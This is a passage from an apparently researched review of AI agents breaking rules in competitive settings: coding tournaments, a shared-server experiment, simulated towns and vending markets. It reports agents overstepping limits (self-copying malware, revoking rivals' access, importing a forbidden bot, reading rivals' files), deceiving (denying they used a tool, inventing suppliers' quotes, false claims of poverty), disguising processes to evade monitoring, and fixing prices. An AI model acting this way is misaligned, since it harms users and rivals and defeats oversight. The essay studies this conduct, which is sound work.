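Zeng and Rudzicz accept part of this. They call the tool collusive because it gives two players an advantage that the others did not agree to and cannot detect, and they don't claim that it violates the game's mechanics. They also note that most models accepted just as often when the prompt did not mention the designer, so permission from an authority cannot explain most of the acceptances. If an agent takes an openly unfair advantage in a game, there is little assurance that it would refuse one in a real auction.

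The last point is fair, but it concerns what agents might do elsewhere. Within the experiment, accepting the tool is best classed as misconduct within the simulation's rules, along with price fixing. Secretly sharing cards is cheating in almost any real card game, but this software gave players a way to do it. An action would be out of bounds only if the simulation had a rule against private contact and an agent found a way around it. Zeng and Rudzicz did not study agents that look for unfair advantages on their own, which they leave to future work.

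GPT-4.1 called the tool unfair in 90% of its explanations for accepting it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 87.5% of its refusals. Both models had just read an offer that described the tool as unfair, so they may only have been repeating that description.

Zeng and Rudzicz got more revealing results when they asked newer models that had accepted a neutrally described tool whether they had done so. When the observer could see only the agent's own report, the two OpenAI models denied having accepted a secret tool in 22 of 120 cases, but never denied having accepted a fair one in 26 cases. This suggests they sometimes treated the secret tool as something to hide, even though no one had told them it was unfair. Claude Opus 5 always told the truth. Claude Sonnet 5 denied having accepted a secret tool every time, but it usually denied having accepted fair tools too, so we can infer little from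 its denials about what it considered unfair.

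## Tournaments between models that write code

Zeng and Rudzicz offered their agents an unfair tool, but in a coding tournament an agent with a command line can look for one itself. The organizers of two such tournaments have reported agents doing this, though neither group published a count of violations or tested the same agents without rivals.

### How a coding tournament works

In a coding tournament, each model writes a program, usually called a bot, that plays on its own. The benchmark *CodeClash* (2025) has a typical format. Each agent keeps its own folder of code for the whole tournament. A round begins with an edit phase, in which each agent can change its code however it likes within a fixed number of turns. The organizers' software then runs the programs against one another and declares a winner or a tie. An agent carries nothing over from earlier rounds except what it saved in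 its folder.

This gives a competitor two opportunities to break rules. During the edit phase, the agent may be able to reach off-limits files or websites. During the match, the agent is absent, but its program runs on the organizers' computer and could crash the game or change the recorded result, which would be environment tampering.

Agents have an incentive to read rivals' programs because all players submit at the same time. A rock-paper-scissors player who has seen the opponent's choice can always win, instead of winning a third of the time by guessing. An agent with a copy of its rival's program could get a similar advantage by running practice matches until its own program won. Players in *CodeClash* normally cannot see each other's code, but one experiment lifts that restriction, so reading a rival's program is not always a violation.

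People have published strong bots for many popular games, so an agent with internet access can download one and submit it as its own without breaking into any system.

### StarSkirmish

*StarCraft: Brood War* is a strategy game in which players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other's buildings. Programmers have written bots to play it for years. In StarSkirmish, created by Kai McPheeters, language models write the bots. McPheeters (2026) described the format in *StarSkirmish Bench* on September 26. Each model has one hour to write a C++ bot that plays Protoss, one of the game's three factions. The model can use a command line and run practice games against other bots, which range from three simple demonstration bots to Stardust, the best bot written by a human.

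In that version, ten models wrote five bots each. These 50 bots and 12 reference bots all played one another six times, and McPheeters converted the results into ratings. Let $G(R)$ be the average chance that a bot with rating $R$ beats one of the reference bots. A model whose five bots have an average rating of $R$ then scores

$$100 \times \frac{G(R) - G(R_{\text{weakest demo}})}{G(R_{\text{Stardust}}) - G(R_{\text{weakest demo}})}$$

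A model that submitted Stardust all five times would score about 100, so Stardust was effectively an answer key.

Less than a week later, on October 2, viewers watched GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 play StarCraft against each other and against human-written bots such as Pluto. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra Gets Frustrated Losing At StarCraft And Decides To Cheat* (Kotzer, 2026) reports that Astra kept losing to the human-written bots, then downloaded Stardust, which Bruce Mackenzie Nielsen wrote in 2020, and used it to replace its own program. McPheeters posted that he was rolling back Astra's code so that it was "not contaminated", and let Astra continue.

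Kotzer's article accuses Astra of lying as well as cheating, but doesn't describe a lie. The claim that Astra "got frustrated" comes from a viewer's post, not from a record of the model's reasoning.

It is also debatable whether Astra broke a rule. In *GPT-6 Astra Tried to Replace Its StarCraft Bot With a Human-Written Rival*, Kicevski (2026) writes that the task was to build a bot, not import a finished one, but asks readers whether importing one would count as cheating. McPheeters also describes the benchmark's task as writing a bot, but the description includes neither the prompt nor any rule about outside code. Some borrowing was clearly acceptable, since every model could read the source code of the demonstration bots.

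Submitting someone else's finished bot is still best classed as an out-of-bounds action, because the test is meant to measure how well a model writes its own. It is a less clear violation than editing a test file after being explicitly told not to. Astra's submission was not tampering or sabotage, since Astra left the match software and its rivals' programs alone. An agent working alone could do much the same by downloading a published solution to its task.

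Neither Kotzer nor Kicevski reports that Claude Opus 5.5 did anything similar. The two models had nearly tied in the September benchmark, so they were probably about equally skilled, but Claude may not have been losing as badly that day. One run of each model is also very weak evidence of a difference between them. If both models cheated in half of their runs, exactly one of them would cheat in half of such pairings. The outcome is consistent with the board games of Phan and colleagues, where Astra sometimes called the forbidden engine and Opus 5.5 never did.

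A few hours after the rollback, McPheeters said Astra could now clear top-tier bots. It is unclear how much of this was Astra's own work. McPheeters mentioned restoring the code but not erasing what the model remembered, and a model that had read Stardust's source could still reuse its ideas.

Astra looked less skilled in the next version of the benchmark. *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), published on October 15, ranked Astra first, clearly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5, but Astra won only 7% of its games against Stardust and two other top human-written bots. However, the benchmark still allowed only an hour, and Astra apparently had much longer on October 2.

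In this version, McPheeters turned off the agents' web tools and blocked all other internet access, which prevented them from downloading a bot. He also found from the run logs that Astra started practicing against the strongest bots early in the hour, while its own bot was still losing to them. Losing is therefore a routine part of how Astra works on this task, and on October 2 the open internet connection may have mattered as much as the losses.

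McPheeters reports no cheating in the new version, which covers 45 runs by nine models. But he describes the logs only as evidence of how agents practiced, so the lack of reported cheating isn't the result of a search for violations.

### LLM Skirmish

The other report concerns agents that tried to read their rivals' programs. LLM Skirmish (2026) is a benchmark in which models write scripts that fight one-on-one battles in a simple strategy game. A player wins by destroying the building that produces the opponent's units. If neither side does this within 2,000 frames, the player with more points wins.

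A tournament has five rounds, and each of the five models plays every other model once per round. After the first round, agents can read the results of their own earlier matches and revise their scripts, but they are not supposed to see what a rival will do next. Each model played 100 matches across five tournaments.

| Model | Wins | Losses | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 85 | 15 | 1778 |
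| GPT 5.2 | 68 | 32 | 1625 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 39 | 61 | 1427 |
| GLM 4.7 | 32 | 68 | 1372 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 26 | 74 | 1297 |

The website that presents these standings says that each agent worked in its own container, an isolated environment with its own files, but it does not mention cheating. Three weeks later, the creator, __cayenne__ (2026), wrote in *A real-time strategy game that AI agents can play* that probably a third of all the code went into hardening this sandbox, because GPT 5.2 "kept trying to cheat by pre-reading its opponent's strategies".

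That fraction measures the programmer's work, not how often the model cheated. The programmer might need to write a lot of code to block a single attempt, or only one fix to block a hundred attempts through the same gap. The post doesn't report how many attempts there were, how many succeeded, whether the instructions forbade reading other players' files, or whether the attempts came before the matches in the standings.

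GPT 5.2 won more than two-thirds of its matches in this game, and by the fifth round it was often the only model that could win a game against Claude Opus 4.5. The three models that lost most of their matches had more reason to look for help, but __cayenne__ doesn't report that any of them cheated. This is some evidence against the idea that agents cheat only when they cannot win honestly. But the weaker models may have been worse at finding the files, and GPT 5.2 may have tried to read them before it knew how well it would do.

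Reading ahead would be most useful to GPT 5.2 against Claude, the one rival it usually couldn't beat. The benchmark's data could show whether reading ahead ever worked, because its creator tested script quality by simulating 7,750 matches in which all 125 scripts played one another. A script tailored to a stolen copy of a rival's program should do unusually well against that program, but not against the scripts the same rival wrote for other rounds. If GPT 5.2's scripts showed this pattern against Claude's, some of its attempts to read ahead probably succeeded.

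An agent working alone has no rival to sabotage or steal a strategy from. The closest equivalent is reading a hidden test or solution. A fair comparison with competing agents would give the solo agent a hidden test file that is as easy to reach as a rival's script, then count how often it opened the file.

### Other arenas

Other arenas provide little evidence of cheating, but some gave agents no way to cheat. Kaggle Game Arena, Google's platform for games between models, opened in August 2025 with a chess tournament in which models received the position as text and replied with a move. They had no tools, so they could not call a chess engine or edit a file. About the worst they could do was make an illegal move, which usually reflects poor play rather than an attempt to cheat. These games can't show how a model would behave if it had a command line.

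*CodeClash* gives agents much more freedom, but it scores how well their programs do against one another. An agent could break a rule in the edit phase without it showing in the win rate.

In *Brood War Bench*, Swerdlow had agents play StarCraft live instead of writing bots. Nineteen combinations of model and reasoning setting played 171 matches, one for each possible pairing. None played above a beginner's level, and many lost badly, but Swerdlow describes no rule-breaking. One agent that had lost its army and main base stayed within the rules by flying its last large building to the opposite corner of the map, and it survived another six minutes.

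OpenAI's agents often sent a worker across the map to attack the opponent's workers or buildings. This worked surprisingly well because the other agents spent dozens of seconds thinking about the intruder while the game went on. The tactic exploits a weakness in the opponent, but it is a legitimate part of the game, like a bluff in poker.

Swerdlow studied how well agents play and doesn't mention checking for violations. If someone checked all 342 performances (two per match) and found none, the true violation rate would probably be below 1%, provided the performances were independent.

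Publicized cases are also a biased sample, because an agent that cheats makes a better story than one that writes a mediocre bot. Even if agents cheat in only 1% of runs, a tournament with 50 runs, like the first StarSkirmish benchmark, has about a 39% chance of at least one incident. Across ten such tournaments, the chance is more than 99%. A few striking incidents could therefore reflect either a low rate of cheating or a high rate that most organizers don't notice.

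None of these tournaments has a solo condition either. The two StarSkirmish benchmarks unintentionally come close to providing one. In September, the models' bots played one another, so each model's success lowered the others' ratings. In October, they played only a fixed set of 13 other bots, so one model's result no longer affected another's, although a leaderboard still compared them. But McPheeters also changed the harness, the reasoning effort, some of the models and the internet access, so even with a full count of violations in both versions, nobody could attribute a difference to the rivalry.

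The October format would still be a good basis for an experiment. A researcher could tell half of the agents that their bots will be ranked against those of rival models, and tell the other half that the same 13 opponents are a test suite for their code, so the difficulty would be identical. Both groups would need the same shortcut, such as a copy of Stardust on a monitored server, and the same explicit rule against using it. With 435 runs in each group, the experiment would be large enough to detect a doubling in the rate of rule-breaking from 5% to 10%. It would take 870 hours of agent time, about 19 times as much as the October benchmark used, but the runs could take place in parallel.

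### Rules for human-written bots

The rules of contests between human-written bots are a useful comparison because organizers have long had to guard against cheating. The annual StarCraft contest at AIIDE, a conference on AI in games, had detailed rules for 2025.

| What a cheat could exploit | AIIDE rule | Reported in the AI tournaments above |
|---|---|---|
| Rivals' files | Bots may not read or write outside their assigned folders | GPT 5.2 in LLM Skirmish |
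| The match software | Crashing the game on purpose or installing malware leads to disqualification and a ban from future contests | No |
| Hidden parts of the map | Bots must turn off the setting that reveals them | No |
| The score record | No separate rule, but the limits on writing files cover it | No |
| Outside code | Entrants must disclose all source code, and bots may not use the internet | GPT-6 Astra in StarSkirmish |

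These rules mainly govern what a bot does during a match, because human entrants write their programs at home. Both incidents with AI agents happened while the agents were still writing their code. It isn't clear that either would have broken AIIDE's rules as written. The ban on internet access applies to bots in play, and no rule explicitly forbids reusing another author's code. Organizers of AI tournaments therefore need additional rules for the writing phase.

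AIIDE is more precise about tricks within the game. It lists eight bugs and tricks that bots may use and forbids all others. Bots may use "mineral walk", which lets workers slip past other units, but not "gas walk" to get through a blocked entrance. An entrant told only to play fairly could not work out that distinction. An AI tournament could be just as precise about code, for instance by allowing libraries and published strategies but not a finished bot. If Astra had imported Stardust after reading such a rule, unclear wording would not have been an excuse.

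The penalties are harder to apply to models. A lifetime ban matters to a programmer who wants to compete again, but a model doesn't normally keep any memory of one run in the next. McPheeters let Astra continue after the rollback, which makes sense for a benchmark because a disqualified model produces no score. But it also means that Astra lost little from the attempt beyond the code he discarded. A warning in the prompt may not help much, since threats of punishment had little effect on cheating in the solo games of Roth and colleagues.

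AIIDE also publishes every entrant's source code after the contest and may reject code that its author deliberately made hard to read, so others can look for copying that the organizers missed. AI tournaments could also publish the full log of each agent's commands, including the failed ones. Outsiders could then count how many times GPT 5.2 tried to open a rival's script and check whether the other four models ever tried.

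## Agents in conflict over shared machines and resources

Agents in coding tournaments usually work in separate folders or containers, so an agent has to get past a barrier before it can damage a rival's program. Agents that administer the same computer face no such barrier. In Anthropic's shared-server experiment, agents with incompatible orders attacked one another using the tools they had for their normal work.

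### Three agents and one server

Anthropic based the experiment on behavior it had seen in real use. Three copies of a Claude model each had a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and access to a fourth, which held the Python program they had to rewrite in different languages. Each episode lasted four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

All the models quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They protected their own versions of the program and attacked the rest with increasingly aggressive malware that copied itself. Some agents disabled accounts, killed processes and removed their rivals' administrator rights.

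One Opus 4.6 agent also planned to disguise its Rust program by making it identify itself as the TypeScript version, so that the TypeScript agent's monitoring software would leave it alone. An Opus 4.8 agent planned to give its process-killing script a harmless-looking name and present it as a system health monitor.

Anthropic classified the episodes by how the conflict ended.

| Outcome | Meaning |
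|---|---|
| Force | One agent locked the others out |
| Passivity | All but one agent refused to continue |
| Truce | All the agents agreed to a resolution, such as standing down |
| Not settled | The conflict was still going on after four hours |

Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time. Most runs with Opus 4.8, Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 settled within two hours. Most runs with two earlier models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, ended by force or never settled. Hyrax's *When Agents Fight* (2026), a blog post from a company that sells automated code checking, reports that 61% of Sonnet 4.6 runs and 60% of Opus 4.6 runs ended by force. These two figures are less certain than the 98% because they do not appear in Anthropic's own text.

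Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 agents often locked the others out before restoring their access and making peace, so a truce at the end doesn't mean that the agents behaved well earlier. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily more cooperative and can take forceful action more quickly. It didn't publish how many agents of each model committed sabotage, so the results show that Mythos 5 is much better than Sonnet 4.6 at ending a conflict, but not that it is less likely to start attacking.

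### How the agents made peace

In many of the runs that ended in a truce, the agents realized that the others had conflicting orders and were not hostile. They left apologies in text files or in the notes attached to their code changes, removed their malicious code and asked for a human to step in. One Opus 4.8 agent wrote that its peers had acted with integrity and that "I behaved badly with the cloaked daemon" (a hidden background program).

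Some Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves with a contest to see which language ran the program fastest or best. In one contest, the Rust agent looked for performance measures that would seem neutral to the others but favor Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and gave up control of the code.

A contest is far less destructive than malware, but the losing agents abandoned their users' instructions under an agreement that no user had approved. A user who asked for a Go version would probably have preferred to hear about the conflict. The Rust agent's choice of measures also shows that an agent can stop sabotaging its rivals and still seek an unfair advantage, in this case through negotiation, which nobody had forbidden.

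### Rivals, obstacles and misunderstandings

This is the clearest evidence so far that agents use tools to sabotage each other. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's experiment on students and the *Cleanup* game, the software supplied an action for harming other players. Anthropic's agents had only general-purpose tools and devised their own attacks, which damaged other agents' actual work. The behavior appeared in every model tested. It fits the prediction from tournament theory that sabotage rises from zero when a rival appears.

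It is less clear whether the agents broke an explicit rule. Anthropic doesn't mention any instruction against interfering with other users, and at least some agents had full administrator rights. One Mythos Preview agent considered revoking its rivals' access and recognized that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that harm against an endless conflict that would leave the server unusable. The agents disguised their programs to hide them from other programs that would have shut them down, so the disguises are weaker evidence that the agents thought they were doing something wrong than a false report to a user would be.

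The agents had no ranking or prize to compete for, and Anthropic reports no version in which one worked alone. A lone agent would have no rival to sabotage, so the most informative comparison would replace the rival with another obstacle. For example, a researcher could give one agent the same task on a server where a scheduled program restores the Python version every ten minutes. If the agent disabled that program as readily as it disabled a rival's, the conflict would look like forceful problem-solving, with the agent treating a rival like any other obstacle.

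A second comparison could test how much of the sabotage came from agents mistaking each other for attackers. The agents had no warning that others were working on the same program, so each saw its work being undone for no apparent reason. A researcher could keep the conflicting orders the same, tell the agents about them at the start, and measure how much sabotage falls. The truces suggest that it could fall a lot, at least for the newer models.

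Every episode also matched a model against copies of itself. If a Mythos 5 agent proposes a truce to two other Mythos 5 agents, they will probably accept, but it might do worse against two Sonnet 4.6 agents that keep escalating. The 98% figure therefore may not hold on a server shared by agents from several companies.

### A flooded job queue

Agents can also harm one another without attacking. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues for a system that could handle only limited traffic. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote background programs that sent requests 30 times per second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs.

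A simple model shows why this happens. Suppose $N$ agents want one slot that is worth $V$ to each of them, every request costs $c$, and an agent's chance of getting the slot equals its share of all requests. An agent that sends $r$ requests while the others send $S$ in total can expect

$$V\,\frac{r}{r+S} - c\,r$$

It keeps adding requests until the next one costs as much as it brings in. If all the agents do this, each of them sends

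$$r = \frac{V(N-1)}{N^2 c}$$

In the model, ten agents competing for one slot worth 100 times the cost of a request send nine requests each, or 90 in total. If that cost falls to a tenth, they send 90 each, or 900 in total. Each agent still has a one-in-ten chance of getting the slot, the same as if each had sent one request. Sending a request uses almost none of a computer program's resources, so the model predicts that agents will send very large numbers of them.

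An agent alone on the system would have no reason to send more than it needed, so competition for the slots can explain the flood even if no agent meant harm. But the flood also depended on all the agents acting alike. Anthropic presents the flood as an example of conformity, because copies of one model tend to make the same choice in the same situation. In Anthropic's pricing game, the same tendency helped sellers collude.

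To the owner of the system, this would look much like a denial-of-service attack, in which someone deliberately overwhelms a server with requests. But it doesn't fit any of the four classes of misconduct. The agents didn't change a scorer or target a rival, and Anthropic doesn't mention any request limit that they broke. Exceeding a stated limit would have been an out-of-bounds action. Anthropic suggests giving agents a shared forum where they can agree on rules for using the system, but expects the benefit to depend on the model and its instructions.

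### Theft in Emergence World

Some agents stole in the simulated towns of *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), although the rules forbade it. The researchers, who work at the company Emergence AI, ran five towns for 15 days, each with ten agents that could talk, vote, publish, trade and use more than 120 tools. Four towns each ran on a different model, and the fifth mixed all four.

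The agents had to compete for credits, which they needed to stay alive. An agent died if its energy reached zero, and recharging cost credits. Each agent started with three credits and could earn more by presenting its achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. It could also steal up to ten credits at a time from a nearby agent. The prompt described theft as illegal and risky, but the same passage included instructions for it.

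In practice, the risk was small. *Guardrails Between Agents* (Hyland-Wood, Robinson and Ewin, 2026) points out that the town had a police station where agents could report crimes, but the reports had no effect and no crime led to a penalty. Victims and bystanders did learn who the thief was, so they could retaliate.

The crime figures below include theft, violence and arson. They come from Desmarais's *AI agents turned to theft, intimidation and collapse in simulated worlds*, except for the exact Gemini count, which comes from Gizmodo. The last column comes from Akkil and colleagues, who checked agents' claims that they were out of credits against the town's records.

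| Town | Crimes | Agents alive at the end | Confirmed false claims of poverty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 10 | 18 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 683 | 10 | 3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 183 in four days | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-5-mini | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed | 352 | 3 | 7 |

Theft in these towns is misconduct that the simulation allows. The researchers supplied a tool for stealing to see whether agents would use it, so using it didn't bypass any technical limit. Such theft is much weaker evidence than an agent writing its own malware.

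### How far scarcity explains the crimes

Credits were equally scarce at the start in every town, yet the number of crimes ranged from 0 to 683. Scarcity alone can't explain the crimes, though it may have affected some models more than others. The agents in greatest need didn't commit the most crimes either. The GPT-5-mini agents all died within seven days and committed only two crimes, while all ten Gemini agents survived and committed the most. But the GPT-5-mini agents did little to survive by honest means, so they may have paid no attention to their energy.

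Most of the recorded crimes couldn't have earned an agent any credits. For the mixed town, Akkil and colleagues list 237 violations: 24 thefts, 55 cases of arson and 158 punches or threats. Their total is lower than the 352 Desmarais reports, and elsewhere their paper attributes 56 fires to an agent that has only 28 in the list. Even so, theft would have to be badly undercounted to make up most of the crimes.

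Some of the thefts also had motives other than need. In the mixed town, a Claude agent called Kade stole twice from a Gemini agent called Flora, but only after Flora had burned down Kade's home twice. In the Grok town, a different agent named Flora stole from a neighbor on the first day, minutes after calling the neighbor a tax evader. The neighbor then threatened to have the whole town hunt the thief. Agents in quarrels like these can keep committing crimes after the original dispute over credits no longer matters.

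The prompt encouraged some of this behavior. Agents had a need called "Influence", and the prompt listed punching and intimidating others among the ways to satisfy it, while warning that violence was criminal. The role instructions also told the intelligence specialist to "Take what you can" and recommended physical confrontations to the conflict mediator. A model that follows such instructions closely may commit crimes because it is playing its assigned role.

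A later study supports this explanation. Hyland-Wood and colleagues rebuilt the town and ran it 79 times with Grok agents, varying how the rules were enforced. In one set of runs, a single agent committed 86% to 100% of the crimes. They attribute that agent's behavior partly to its prompt. The agent received 54 of the 57 penalties, but the median time between a penalty and the same agent's next crime was one simulated hour. If the other agents faced the same shortage of credits, the shortage doesn't explain why one agent committed nearly all the crimes.

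Blocking the harmful actions worked better than punishing them. When the software blocked every crime before it took effect, no crimes occurred in 18 runs. Agents still made 341 attempts, so a town with no recorded crime may contain agents that are trying to commit one. Hyland-Wood and colleagues helped design the software they were testing, but they registered their plans in advance and reported every run.

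An agent's neighbors may affect its rule-breaking more than scarcity does. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions in their own town and in 0.4% in the mixed town, where credits were just as scarce at the start. The rate for Claude agents rose slightly, from zero in their own town to 0.04% in the mixed town. These rates come from one run of each town, and the mixed town had only three Grok agents. Akkil and colleagues say that the results illustrate what can happen and don't establish causes. Hyland-Wood and colleagues also found large differences between runs with identical rules.

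Agents' false claims that they had run out of credits are the best sign that competition for credits affected behavior. In the Claude town, no Claude agent stole, but some lied to get credits. They told others that they had none left and would shut down without help, when the records showed that they still had some. The 18 confirmed cases came from at most about six episodes, because one agent often repeated the same claim to several others.

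The experiment did not include a town where credits were plentiful. A researcher could make recharging free in half of the runs and keep the models, roles and tools the same. If false claims of poverty disappeared while punches and arson continued, competition for resources would explain the lying but little of the violence.

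## Agents competing in simulated markets

Every town in *Emergence World* had ten agents, so the experiment couldn't show how any of them would have behaved alone. Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that tests AI agents by letting them run businesses, has a simulation with solo and competitive versions. In Vending-Bench 2, one agent runs a vending machine for a simulated year, and in Vending-Bench Arena, several agents run machines at the same location. These are the closest existing pair of solo and competitive tests, although the published results are mostly examples and a few counts. Agents lied and withheld refunds in both tests, and many in Arena also fixed prices with their rivals.

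### How the two tests work

The first version of *Vending-Bench* (Petersson, 2025) tested whether a language model could keep a simple business running over a very long task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini made a profit in most runs. The main problem at the time was competence, as every model had runs that failed, for instance after the agent misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order.

Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, the current version, is harder. The agent starts with $500 and pays $2 a day for its location. It searches the internet for wholesalers, orders by email, moves stock from storage to the machine and sets prices. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. Some suppliers overcharge or try to swap the goods after agreeing on a deal, others go out of business, and unhappy customers email to demand refunds. A full year takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

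The agent is scored on its bank balance at the end of the year. Under the prompt, it will be "judged solely" on that balance, and at least one version also included an instruction to do "whatever it takes" to maximize it. If the agent fails to pay the daily fee for more than ten days in a row, the software ends the run early, so a failing business can get an agent shut down even when it has no rivals.

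The Arena uses the same business, but the agents share a location and can email one another, trade goods and send money. TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, reports that agents in the July 2026 games knew the others were AIs but not which model ran which machine, because they went by human pseudonyms. Agents could also complain to the management, but TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that every complaint received the same automated reply that it "may or may not be acted upon", and that nobody ever intervened.

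Each agent in the Arena is scored on its own balance rather than its rank, so rivals can all gain by keeping their prices high. TechRepublic describes the agents' mission as making more money than the other models. If the prompt includes that instruction, it gives agents a second goal that the solo version lacks.

In the solo game, no one else sells to the agent's customers, but the agent still has conflicts with its suppliers. Any discount it negotiates on wholesale prices comes out of the supplier's revenue, and some suppliers try to exploit the agent.

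### Why a price floor pays

In *Bertrand competition*, firms selling the same product each set their own price, and customers buy from the cheapest. The Arena comes close to this. Its customers almost always pick the cheapest option, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Suppose two vending machines stand side by side, each can of soda costs its seller $1.00, and 60 customers a day will each buy one can for up to $2.50. If the prices are equal, the customers split evenly. Prices move in steps of five cents.

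| Prices | Machine A's daily profit | Machine B's daily profit |
|---|---|---|
| Both charge $2.50 | $45.00 | $45.00 |
| A charges $2.45, B charges $2.50 | $87.00 | $0 |
| Both charge $1.05 | $1.50 | $1.50 |

When both sellers charge $2.50, either can nearly double its profit by cutting its price by five cents. The other then has to respond, and the price falls until it reaches $1.05, where another cut would leave no profit. Each seller therefore earns 30 times as much under an agreement never to charge less than $2.50 as it does in a price war.

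Each seller is still tempted to break the agreement. If a betrayal starts a price war that lasts for the rest of the game, a seller with $N$ days left does better by keeping its word when

$$45N > 87 + 1.5(N-1)$$

This is true whenever at least two days remain. A large cartel is more fragile than a small one. With eight sellers instead of two, each seller's share of the agreed profit is $11.25 a day, so the agreement is worth keeping only if at least eight days remain.

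Agents in the Arena agree on price floors, even though the known end date gives them another reason to undercut each other. The game ends after exactly one year, and nobody can punish a betrayal on the last day, so both sellers should undercut then. Since they know this, they also have no reason to hold back on the day before, and so on back to the start, so by strict logic no floor should survive.

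Language models can also keep prices high without communicating with each other. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had GPT-4 agents repeatedly set prices in a simulated market. The agents settled on prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to collude. Small changes in the instructions affected how high the prices went.

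*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal et al., 2025) studied a market in which buyers and sellers both post offers and a trade takes place when two offers match. Sellers colluded more when they could message one another. The sellers in Anthropic's pricing game also used their private channel to agree on prices.

These experiments can show how communication or wording affects collusion, but not how much misconduct a rival adds. Price fixing and sabotage both require a rival, so the solo baseline for each is zero by definition. A lone seller in the example above would also charge $2.50, but would be doing nothing wrong.

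### Claude models and GPT-5.5

Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, was the first model whose behavior in these tests attracted wide attention. Working alone, it finished with an average of just over $8,000, compared with just under $5,500 for Gemini 3 Pro, according to Futurism. It saved some money by lying. According to Claude World, a site about Anthropic's models, it got a 40% discount from one supplier by claiming to order more than 500 units a month from that supplier alone, when it had been buying from competitors. TechRadar's *Claude surprised researchers by running a vending machine business* reports that the model also avoided paying refunds.

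In the Arena, Opus 4.6 persuaded its three rivals (Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2) to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. When they agreed, it wrote, "My pricing coordination worked!"

In April, GPT-5.5 beat Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) cites OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying that GPT-5.5 won with clean tactics while Opus 4.7 lied to suppliers and denied refunds. Altman has an obvious interest in that description, but Andon Labs later supported it, finding that the prices GPT-5.5 quoted to suppliers were accurate and that it never accepted an invitation to collude in its games against Anthropic's next two models.

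The first of those, Opus 4.8, came out in May. Andon Labs found no case of it deceiving anyone, but it did fix prices, less often than its predecessors. In one run it agreed to a rival's proposal to fix prices, raised its main drink prices by about 34% and later noted that "the collusion held perfectly". It also threatened other sellers with a price war if they went below the agreed price.

Opus 4.8 seems to have given more weight to penalties than to ethics. Before that price rise, it considered whether it could "get reported for" collusion, since agents had a tool for reporting unfair behavior. It concluded that the rules did not prohibit coordination. On another occasion it turned down a deal as "probably against the rules". An older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, had refused to collude on ethical grounds. A model focused on penalties might behave well where someone enforces them, but penalties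 did little to stop the worst offender in Hyland-Wood and colleagues' simulated town.

Opus 4.8 was also bad at business. It sent about thirty times as much money to fraudulent wholesalers as Opus 4.7 did, and agreed to pay honest ones about twice as much. In the Arena, it charged far more for a Coke than its competitors did and refused to lower the price even after sales stopped. So its honesty toward suppliers may have come partly from a lack of skill, because an agent that barely negotiates has few occasions to invent a quote from a rival supplier.

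### Fable 5 and the effect of sending more email

In June, Claude Fable 5 played five Arena games against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Fable 5 was the only one of the three to propose fixing prices. Opus 4.8 accepted such proposals.

Five games is a small sample, so Andon Labs ran 24 more in other business simulations. Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If the two models were equally inclined to collude, a gap at least this large would still occur by chance about one time in ten, so a real difference is plausible but not established.

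Fable 5 also had more opportunities to make deals, because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Andon Labs checked whether this explained the cartels and found that Fable 5 still tried to coordinate more than twice as often per email. Together, these figures imply that it sent at least twelve times as many coordinating messages. A developer worried about the total amount of price fixing would care about both the number of emails and the rate of coordination, since an agent with an average inclination to collude can still start many cartels if it sends enough emails.

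In one run, Fable 5 ruled out price fixing as "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation". Later in the same run, it considered proposing a price agreement to a competitor and noted that the deal could pass as "market stabilization". It also planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could control the competitor's supply. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview had already used control of a competitor's supply to dictate its prices. Using supply this way comes close to sabotage, but the software allowed agents to trade with one another and to stop trading.

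None of this helped Fable 5 win. It finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

### Opus 5 and the wrong $11,182

The games that attracted the most press coverage took place in July, when Claude Opus 5 faced OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. According to TechFeed, GPT-5.6 Sol came first in the Arena with about $7,400, Opus 5 second with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 third with about $3,200. Several outlets misreported the result. TechRepublic gives Opus 5's balance after a year of "competitive" operation as $11,182, and Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) says Opus 5 finished first with that amount. Andon Labs lists $11,181.87 as Opus 5's average over five solo runs.

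Putting the solo figure in the wrong place makes the model that cheated the most appear to have won by a wide margin, when it actually came second.

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six of its Arena games. At one point it recognized that fixing prices could violate the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, but it later proposed price floors and dividing products among the sellers. It also invented competitors' quotes when negotiating with suppliers. According to TechRepublic, Opus 5 broke 11 truces across all runs, compared with two for GPT-5.6 Sol and one for Kimi K3.

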